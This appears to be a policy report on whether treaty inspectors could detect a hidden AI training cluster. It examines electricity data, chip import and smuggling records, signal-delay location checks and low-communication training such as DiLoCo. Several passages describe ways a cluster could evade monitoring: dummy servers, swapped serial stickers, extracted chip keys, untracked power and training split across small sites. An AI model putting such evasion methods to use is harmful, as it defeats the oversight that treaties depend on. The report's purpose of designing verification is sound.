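National electricity figures can reveal abnormal demand, as they did in Kazakhstan. Cryptocurrency miners moved there in large numbers in 2021, and by late that year they were using more than 1,500 MW, about two thirds of it unregistered, according to bne IntelliNews. The energy ministry noticed the abnormal growth and blamed miners, but its statement in November covered the previous ten months, long enough for three training runs of 100 days. The figures were also rough. The ministry put growth at 8 per cent, while KOREM's *Kazakhstan's Energy Minister Discusses Crypto-Mining and Its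 Impact on the Power System* gives 6.1 per cent for the full year. The difference is around 250 MW, enough to supply six clusters of the middle size.

On 25 January 2022 a blackout cut power to southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan for about twelve hours. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* treats it as the culmination of months of excess demand. Qazaq Green (2022) reported that the grid operator cancelled all planned supplies to miners for the last week of the month. In three days that February, teams from the energy ministry and the police shut down 34 illegal sites with a combined 202 MW, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The sites averaged 5.9 MW, almost exactly the smallest reference size. A government that sends out inspection teams can therefore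 find sites that small quickly, although the 202 MW was only about a fifth of the unregistered mining.

Iran has been looking for longer, with less success. Fortune (2021) reported that in May 2021 about 85 per cent of the country's mining was unlicensed and the government was enlisting spies to find machines hidden in homes and mosques. According to Parshall, the authorities had seized 240,000 machines in three years by March 2025. But Tavanir estimated that about 700,000 illegal machines were still running, using about 2,000 MW, Iran International reported. The National (2026) reported that the deputy energy minister was still expressing frustration in June 2026.

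Officials there disagree about how much power is missing. The head of Tehran Province's distribution company put mining at 427,000 machines and 1,400 MW, WANA reported. That is 600 MW below Tavanir's estimate, a gap one and a half times the power draw of the largest reference cluster. His company had found 104 illegal farms in the province, which together used about 3.4 MW. Some farms were discovered because they overloaded the local network. At one site, neighbours complained about voltage drops, Iran International reported. The most revealing measurement came by accident, when the internet went down during the 2025 conflict with Israel and national demand fell by 2,400 MW. Tavanir attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines going idle, though some of it was probably due to wartime closures of shops and offices.

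In Malaysia, crypto miners mostly tampered with meters or connected to the grid illegally. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) reports that the national utility, TNB, found 14,489 premises where miners stole power between 2020 and 2025, and lost 5.14 billion ringgit. At an illustrative price of half a ringgit per kWh, that loss equals about 10 TWh, or an average of nearly 200 MW over six years. TNB has been getting better at detecting theft. Its smart meters exposed 379 thefts of all kinds in 2021 and 1,900 in 2025, according to Parshall, and it also uses drones, handheld thermal cameras and meters on local transformers.

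A 40 MW cluster should be easier to find than bitcoin miners using the same power across a thousand garages, because it is one customer on one line. In most other ways, the cluster would be harder to find. Utilities look for miners who steal power because the theft costs them money, but they don't have that reason to look for a cluster that pays its bills. Mining also leaves public traces. Fortune (2022) reported that about 12 per cent of the world's bitcoin computing power vanished within hours when Kazakhstan's internet went down in January 2022. Regulators in the Chinese province of Jiangsu found 4,502 mining addresses from their internet traffic. A training cluster in one building doesn't have to exchange data with the outside while it works, so cutting the internet wouldn't stop it.

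The governments of Iran, Kazakhstan and Malaysia also wanted to find the miners. Bhutan is the better comparison for a host that knows about the cluster and keeps it secret, because the state itself was mining. Its sovereign wealth fund, which also owns the national power-generating company, began mining in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023) reports that four of the mines stayed undisclosed until November 2023, when Forbes located them with satellite images and help from people who knew about the investments. The accounts that recorded the 61 per cent jump in consumption were published later. They put most of the country's electricity use under manufacturing, and the categories that The Bhutanese lists don't include cryptocurrency. Anyone relying on published statistics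 would have noticed the jump after the journalists had found the mines, and still wouldn't have known what the power was for.

### Power that never reaches the grid

A cluster with its own power station does not need to buy electricity from a utility. Gas turbines are the obvious choice, since xAI has already used them at Memphis. A 40 MW plant running at 40 per cent efficiency burns fuel at a rate of 100 MW. If the fuel is diesel, that is about 240,000 litres, or seven road tankers, a day for months. Customs officers, depot managers and people who live along the road would notice. Gas from a pipeline is harder to notice, and in a country that produces its own gas, the only record may be the producer's.

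Hydropower is harder to check because it needs no fuel deliveries. Wasil and colleagues list putting a data centre inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. Cryptocurrency miners had apparently considered something similar, because China's planning agency banned them from taking power by direct line from small hydro plants during its 2021 crackdown. At a dam that generates 1,000 MW, a 40 MW cluster would take 4 per cent of the output before it reached the first meter. Inspectors could compare the plant's recorded output with the river's flow, but the comparison would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to reveal the cluster.

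Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly assemble hundreds of megawatts for a training run using naval reactors, though not easily. The United States has at least 100 of these reactors, each able to supply between tens and low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A low-capability state has none, so the danger would come from a major power lending one to a friendly host.

Parshall is less worried about large industrial sites with their own generators. In a well-documented economy, a plant that diverted 32 MW would have to cut either its production or its exports of power, and both appear in other records. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are big enough that 32 MW would be at most a fifth of their load. Many low-capability states would have only a handful of such sites, and inspectors could visit them all. But those states are less likely to keep the production statistics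 and emissions reports that Parshall's argument depends on.

### What size, in what kind of country?

How much electricity data can rule out depends mostly on the grid and on whether inspectors can see the utility's own records. These are rough judgements for a cluster that takes its power from the grid:

| Type of country | From published figures | From an honest utility's records |
|---|---|---|
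| Small grid, slow growth | 400 MW almost certainly, 40 MW probably | All three sizes |
| Small grid with a mining or data-centre boom | 400 MW probably | 400 MW and 40 MW probably, 6.5 MW perhaps |
| Medium grid, steady growth | 400 MW probably | 400 MW almost certainly, 40 MW probably, 6.5 MW perhaps |
| Large grid with heavy industry, high losses or power cuts | None dependably | 400 MW almost certainly, 40 MW probably, 6.5 MW perhaps |

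If the host is hiding the cluster, inspectors can't get the data in the right-hand column, and the published figures are only as reliable as the government that issued them. Inspectors would then depend on records the host doesn't control, such as a neighbouring state's meters on a shared power line.

Countries can also move between rows. The Bhutanese reports that Bhutan had a declared 500 MW bitcoin mine by December 2025. The newspaper's article *2025 generation better than 2024 as winter power import starts* reports that the country's peak demand had risen to about 1,470 MW, from 1,026 MW the previous winter. Parshall assumes that a hidden load can go unnoticed if it is no more than a fifth of its host's load. Under that assumption, the mine could conceal 100 MW of AI chips, enough for two middle-sized clusters, without a visible change in its electricity bill.

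## Do import and sales records account for the chips?

A bitcoin mine's electricity bill could hide the power a cluster uses, but the cluster also needs chips. Low-capability states make no advanced chips, so every AI chip in the country came from a foreign factory, and someone sold it and moved it across a border. In chip accounting, inspectors compare the chips that companies made and shipped with the chips at declared sites. Any missing chips may be in a hidden cluster.

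### Adding up one country's chips

For a single country, the sum is:

unexplained chips = imports − re-exports − failures − declared stock

Failures are chips that broke or that their owners scrapped. None of the terms is exact, so the result is a range. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for".

This example compares two imaginary countries, a small importer and a regional hub with a hundred times the imports. It assumes that in both countries the figures could be wrong by 10 per cent for imports, 20 per cent for re-exports, 50 per cent for failures and 2 per cent for declared stock, which inspectors can count by hand.

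| H100-equivalents | Small importer | Regional hub |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 3,000 ± 300 | 300,000 ± 30,000 |
| Re-exports | 200 ± 40 | 120,000 ± 24,000 |
| Failures | 100 ± 50 | 10,000 ± 5,000 |
| Declared stock | 2,600 ± 52 | 165,000 ± 3,300 |
| Unexplained | 100 ± 310 | 5,000 ± 39,000 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squares. For the hub:

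√(30,000² + 24,000² + 5,000² + 3,300²) ≈ 39,000

The small importer has at most about 400 unexplained chips, so its records would rule out even the smallest reference cluster of 5,000. The hub could have as many as 44,000 unexplained chips, enough for the middle reference cluster of 30,000.

Most low-capability states would resemble the small importer, which helps inspectors only if the import records are largely complete. The sum starts from recorded imports, so if smugglers bring in 30,000 chips declared as something else, or the paperwork places those chips in another country, they never enter the first row and the 10 per cent error doesn't cover them. How often that happens matters much more than how carefully inspectors count the recorded chips.

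### What customs officers write down

Nearly all countries classify traded goods with the same list of six-digit codes, the Harmonized System. The list has no code specifically for AI chips, which can fall under at least four of its codes.

| Code | Category | AI goods in it | Other goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips | Chips for phones, cars and washing machines |
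| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Boards carrying AI chips | Memory modules, cases, gaming cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete servers | Ordinary servers and office computers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some servers and add-on cards | Many other devices |

Analysts use different trade codes to track AI hardware. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) places graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, mainly under a ten-digit code within 8473.30, but has to compare countries on the first six digits because not every country reports all ten. World Trade Atlas warns that codes this broad can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

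OEC puts world imports in 2023 at $304 billion under the processor code and $35 billion under its server code. The hardware for a middle-sized cluster costs about $1 billion, which would be 0.3 per cent of the first total and 3 per cent of the second. In a country that normally imports $50 million of computers a year, the same purchase would be obvious in the import records if it were recorded truthfully.

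According to Taiwanese government figures cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of GPUs in April 2025 and $6.45 billion worth in the first four months of the year. At $35,000 a chip, April's imports would be about 78,000 chips, enough for two and a half middle-sized clusters. But Malaysia was building data centres very quickly, so large imports were to be expected.

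Malaysia's exports are more suspicious. The exporting and importing countries both record each legal shipment, so analysts can compare the two sets of figures, known as mirror statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses this method for its $3 billion smuggling estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat fewer at smugglers' prices.

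Mirror statistics never match exactly. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and exporters usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Neither could plausibly produce a sixfold difference. Some countries also leave goods that pass through free-trade zones out of their export figures, which could explain more of the difference.

The comparison was possible because the Chinese importers had little reason to lie. American rules forbade the shipments, but Epoch AI notes that selling such chips isn't illegal inside China. A government hiding a cluster, by contrast, would leave the servers out of its import figures, so inspectors would look for exports to that country with no matching import.

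Export and import figures will match but both be wrong if the paperwork misdescribes the goods at both ends. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). They later stopped another $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both consignments were due to go on to another Asian country. If each of the 72 servers held eight H100s, building a middle-sized cluster would take about 50 such consignments, and customs would have to miss nearly all of them.

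Few smugglers describe their goods honestly in trade records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China. It found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth $13.4 million, which would be fewer than 400 chips at $35,000 each. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, and the smuggling estimates below suggest they understate it by a factor of more than a thousand.

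### What suppliers know

Companies keep much better records than customs officers do, because they need to bill one another and honour warranties.

| Supplier | What its records contain | Where it usually loses track |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Wafers made for each chip designer | When the wafers leave for packaging |
| Memory maker | Memory stacks sold to each buyer | At the packaging plant |
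| Chip designer | Serial numbers and first buyers | At the first resale |
| Server builder | Which chips are in which server, and the delivery address | At the first resale |
| Cloud company | Chips installed and customers billed | When customers sublet |
| Maker of chillers, transformers or generators | Capacity, delivery address and often a service contract | At a second-hand sale |

Records from the top of the table are good for counting the world's chips. AI chips need advanced logic, specialised packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in stacks. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* compares the output of finished chips with the supply of all three. An H100 has five working stacks, so 30,000 H100s contain 150,000 stacks, and a chip designer that understated its production would have to account for the extra memory. These counts are currently estimates,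 because companies don't disclose exact sales of most chip types and Epoch AI has to work back from revenue, but a treaty could require companies to disclose the figures.

Finding out where each chip went is much harder. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion probably came from his "customer's customer's customer". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone and never needed to know where its chips ended up.

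American law provides only part of the record. Exporters must file shipping data for most high-value goods that leave the United States, and must keep their export records for five years. But chips made in Taiwan and sold in Asia may never enter the United States. A licence application would name the buyer and the user, but in one Los Angeles case, prosecutors said that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore had needed no licence at the time. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would now need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

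A licence rule covers only the countries it names, and smugglers can move to others. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on smuggling, and drafts a rule that would require exporters to notify the government of AI chip sales. A treaty inspectorate would want a similar rule for every country that also required notice each time the chips were resold or transferred.

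Makers of heavy equipment could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chip trade. A 40 MW site with full backup needs about 16 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, a few dozen chillers or a couple of big cooling towers, and at least one large transformer, which is usually built to order. Hospitals, mines and factories also buy this equipment, so one order proves nothing. But if all of it went to a single warehouse with no declared data centre, inspectors would have reason to visit. Smugglers who forged papers for the chips might not have forged them for the chillers. A 6.5 MW site would be harder to spot because it needs only about three generators, and a large hospital might buy as many.

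### How many chips go missing

American export controls on AI chips have been a large, unplanned test of supplier records. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have moved them there through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is equal to about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

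Epoch AI reached that figure from two directions. It began with the supply outside China, adding up alleged cases from indictments and press investigations to get about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that total came from two cases, involving the companies Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

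Epoch AI also estimated sales inside China. Journalists had found dozens of vendors, so it multiplied a plausible number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by a very wide range of sales per vendor (204 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for buyers who bypassed them. This gave about 700,000, and a weighted blend of the two estimates gave 660,000.

The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but says the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. It based the one-quarter figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the share for chips.

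Other estimates are similar. According to Epoch AI, CNAS estimated the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at ChinaTalk estimated the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk projected its figure from the CNAS one and Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS. Some of the raw data is also poor. In one search, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were "patchy and likely unreliable". Smuggling also grew faster than expected. CNAS (2023) had guessed that smugglers would move hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled chips into China in 2023.

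For a treaty, the width of the range matters more than the central estimate. The ends of Epoch AI's interval are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, enough for more than 40 middle-sized clusters. Most of the missing chips presumably went to China, where the buyers were. But analysts can't count the chips smuggled into China to within a million, even though it is closely watched, so they can hardly be sure that 30,000 didn't go to a low-capability state such as Paraguay.

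### Dummy servers and swapped stickers

The largest prosecution involves employees of the American server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company that had no room to store or use so many, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

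The buyer passed at least one inspection. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. If each server held eight chips, in the mix that Epoch AI estimates for the case as a whole, 2,107 real servers would amount to about 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a cluster of the middle reference size.

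The Commerce Department's own inspectors were due that December. The indictment cites a recording of the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before the inspection. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. The trick wasn't new. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited a 2024 investigation that found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

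The closest thing to chip accounting in practice is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. That left about 50,000 GPUs, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for. The count does not establish where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that nobody diverted any of them.

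On 8 December 2026, prosecutors connected the two cases for the first time. They charged a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, with financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging to ship the servers to China, Oreskovic reports. Shao allegedly used companies he owned to hide who the orders were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs.

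Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users in deals worth about $390 million (Fortune, 2025). Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. Houston prosecutors describe a warehouse where Nvidia's markings were replaced with the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. That would be enough for the smallest reference cluster.

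Many of these paper trails were correct up to the third country but false about what happened next, so a gap would appear in the third country's account and not in the final destination's. If smugglers move 50,000 chips from Malaysia to China, Malaysia's account is 50,000 short, and inspectors might raise a false alarm about a hidden Malaysian cluster. If the chips go to Paraguay instead, Malaysia's account looks the same and Paraguay's still balances at zero.

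| How a hidden cluster got its chips | The host's account | Where a gap might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Bought openly and never declared | Short by the size of the cluster | In the host's account |
| Diverted from a buyer in another country | Balances | In the other country's account |
| Moved from a major power's own stock | Balances | In the major power's account |
| Left out of the factory's production figures | Balances | Between the factory's materials and its output |

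The small importer's error of 310 chips would matter only in the top row. A national account can rule out an open purchase that the government failed to declare. To rule out a smuggled cluster, inspectors would need accounts for every country that handles chips, and the hubs' accounts have the largest errors.

Chips in transit make this accounting harder. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stored chips would fill 20 middle-sized clusters. If 5 per cent of them went elsewhere, enough for one such cluster, detecting the loss would require physically checking the boxes.

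These cases show that a buyer with money can get tens of thousands of chips past the paperwork, though none involves a low-capability state that kept smuggled chips for its own cluster. In May 2025, Huang dismissed reports of diversion by pointing out that one Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. A middle-sized cluster would need about 165 such systems, or 330 tonnes, which a large cargo aircraft could carry in three or four loads. By December 2026, Huang was telling senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

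### Locating a chip by its signal delay

Stickers and invoices can be false, but no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server measures how long the reply takes:

maximum distance = reply time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away by fibre, or 600 km even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so the chip isn't there. An owner can't make a reply arrive sooner, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be far away, the network might be bad, or the owner might have delayed the reply.

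IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges that such a scheme could run on software alone and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It would be less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another location.

CSET reviewed several ways to check where chips are, including inspections by video and inventory software. Feldgoise says only signal-delay checks and physical inspections currently meet all of CSET's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them. Feldgoise adds that signal-delay checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections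 as a supplement.

Tech Policy Press published an objection that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That matters less for this treaty, because an undeclared cluster is a violation whoever uses it. Imprecision is a bigger problem, because a bound of 400 km can place a chip in roughly the right country but can't distinguish its declared building from a warehouse across town, or Johor from Singapore.

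The method can do little about chips already sold, which total about 17 million H100-equivalents. A software update could add the check to some of them, but whoever ran a hidden cluster would refuse to install it or keep the cluster offline. IAPS therefore recommends pairing the check with a central chip registry, so that investigators at least have a serial number and a last known owner for any chip that doesn't reply. A chip may also fail to reply because it is broken, in storage or on a secure network. If 3 per cent of a million registered chips stopped replying for ordinary reasons, investigators would have 30,000 to explain.

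The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The options include signal-delay checks and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so a cheat could prepare for them. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would apparently not cover a cluster that was already in place and stayed there.

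In early December 2026 the bill was still pending, as one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

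Nvidia seems to think it could comply. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says the company privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put that in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia also has its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which would help an honest operator prove where its chips are. But customers choose whether to install it, so a dishonest operator would leave it off.

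### Chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips, partly because a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. They also point out that a treaty limits what people do with AI chips, so chips are the right thing to count. Requiring states to declare every data centre above, say, 5 MW would expose classified government sites. Inspectors would also waste time on data centres with no AI chips, though they would waste little in a country with few data centres. Finally, the chip supply chain has fewer than 20 factories for inspectors to watch.

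Inspectors at the factories in this narrow supply chain could establish how many chips exist, which would be much better than estimating from revenue, but they would miss smuggling like that in the cases above. Those smugglers got their servers from server builders and resellers, after the chips had left the factory. Scher and Thiergart recognise this risk, since their low-tech version of chip tracking depends on preventing smuggling.

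Scher and Thiergart write that a state could probably hide 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". Chip accounting, if it works, prevents the state from getting them. But if a project has already obtained 30,000 chips through a pharmaceutical company or an estate agency, the accounting has failed, and inspectors would have to find the building, the power supply or a person willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data-centre construction, with more weight on the chips.

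Chip tracking would be weakest if a major power moved part of its own stock to a friendly country. The major power would not need to deceive a supplier or reseller, and inspectors could notice 30,000 H100-equivalents missing only if their count of its stock were accurate to better than 2 per cent. Estimates from revenue are much less accurate than that. A registry of serial numbers might be accurate enough if inspectors could read the number from the chip itself rather than from a sticker.

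A registry would also take years to become useful, because it would start with new chips. Missing older chips could remain a concern even as some fail and newer ones outperform them. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, 30,000 H100s that disappear today could, in two years, train a model that would now take 270,000. An inspectorate would therefore need to trace old chips as well as register new ones.

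## What if the training is spread over many small sites?

Thirty thousand missing chips could be spread over several buildings. If six sites with 5,000 chips each could train a single model together, inspectors looking for a 40 MW hall would find none, because each hall would use only about 6.5 MW. Slow connections between sites long made this impractical. They matter much less in low-communication training, where the separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally.

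### Why ordinary training needs fast links

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which lists how each of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, should change to improve its predictions. To speed this up, developers give copies of the model to many groups of chips and split the batch among them. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, and the groups have to exchange gradients at every step, which may last only seconds.

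Big models create more traffic because they don't fit in one chip's memory. Developers divide the model among several chips, which pass results back and forth many times within each training step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in one cluster exchange tens of gigabytes per second. Sites connected over the public internet exchange hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the rate between servers.

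Every group also has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A company that owns the whole cluster can swap in a spare machine and restart from a saved copy. Restarting is harder when the machines are in different places and belong to different people.

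Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years with the ordinary method and home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known way around the problem is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

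1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these changes.
4. An outer optimiser applies the average change to the model from step 1, and every site receives the result.

In symbols, with θ for the full set of parameters and M for the number of sites:

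change at site m: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

average change: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

new shared model: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

An optimiser is a rule for turning a suggested change into an actual one. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08 and the new shared value is 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total of earlier changes, with older ones counting for less. It therefore moves a parameter further when successive rounds push it in the same direction.

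DiLoCo saves communication because the sites work alone for so long. Take a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, and steps that last 10 seconds:

10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 GB = 160 gigabits per exchange

Exchange at every step: 160 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds = 16 Gbit/s

Exchange every 500 steps: 160 gigabits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 32 Mbit/s

A 16 Gbit/s connection is data-centre equipment, while many homes have 32 Mbit/s. The drawback is that each copy of the model adapts to its own data, so the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good models can be worse than either.

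### What the experiments found

Douillard and colleagues tested how much the drift matters in 2023, in experiments that were tiny by today's standards. In the main one, they took a model of 150 million parameters that had already had some ordinary training and continued training it with eight workers that exchanged changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means better predictions, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. Adding workers soon stopped helping. The perplexity was 14.91 with 16 workers and 14.96 with 64, although the 64 did four times as much computation as the 16.

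In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how DiLoCo performs as models grow. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies, exchanging changes every 30 steps, and tuned the settings for each combination. With eight copies, loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary training at the smallest size but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two copies, loss at 2.4 billion was slightly lower than with ordinary training. The team used these results to predict good settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo beat ordinary training at both sizes, as predicted.

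The largest run so far produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. To keep the exchanges short, each participant sent only its largest changes, heavily rounded, which made an update 146 times smaller.

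Lidin and colleagues say downloads were limited to 500 megabits per second, but that doesn't fit their other figures. Their compression settings give updates of about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of those in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. They may have meant megabytes, in which case the participants had data-centre connections rather than household ones.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. The data and recipes also differed, and Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the scores don't cleanly compare the training methods. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model that users would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find a little old-fashioned in 2026.

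The original DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips keeps training while a central coordinator collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one test of a 5-billion-parameter model, the average score on text benchmarks was 69.8, against 70.1 for ordinary training. In a simulation of the breakdowns that 1.2 million chips would have, the eight groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training.

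*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across real sites in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

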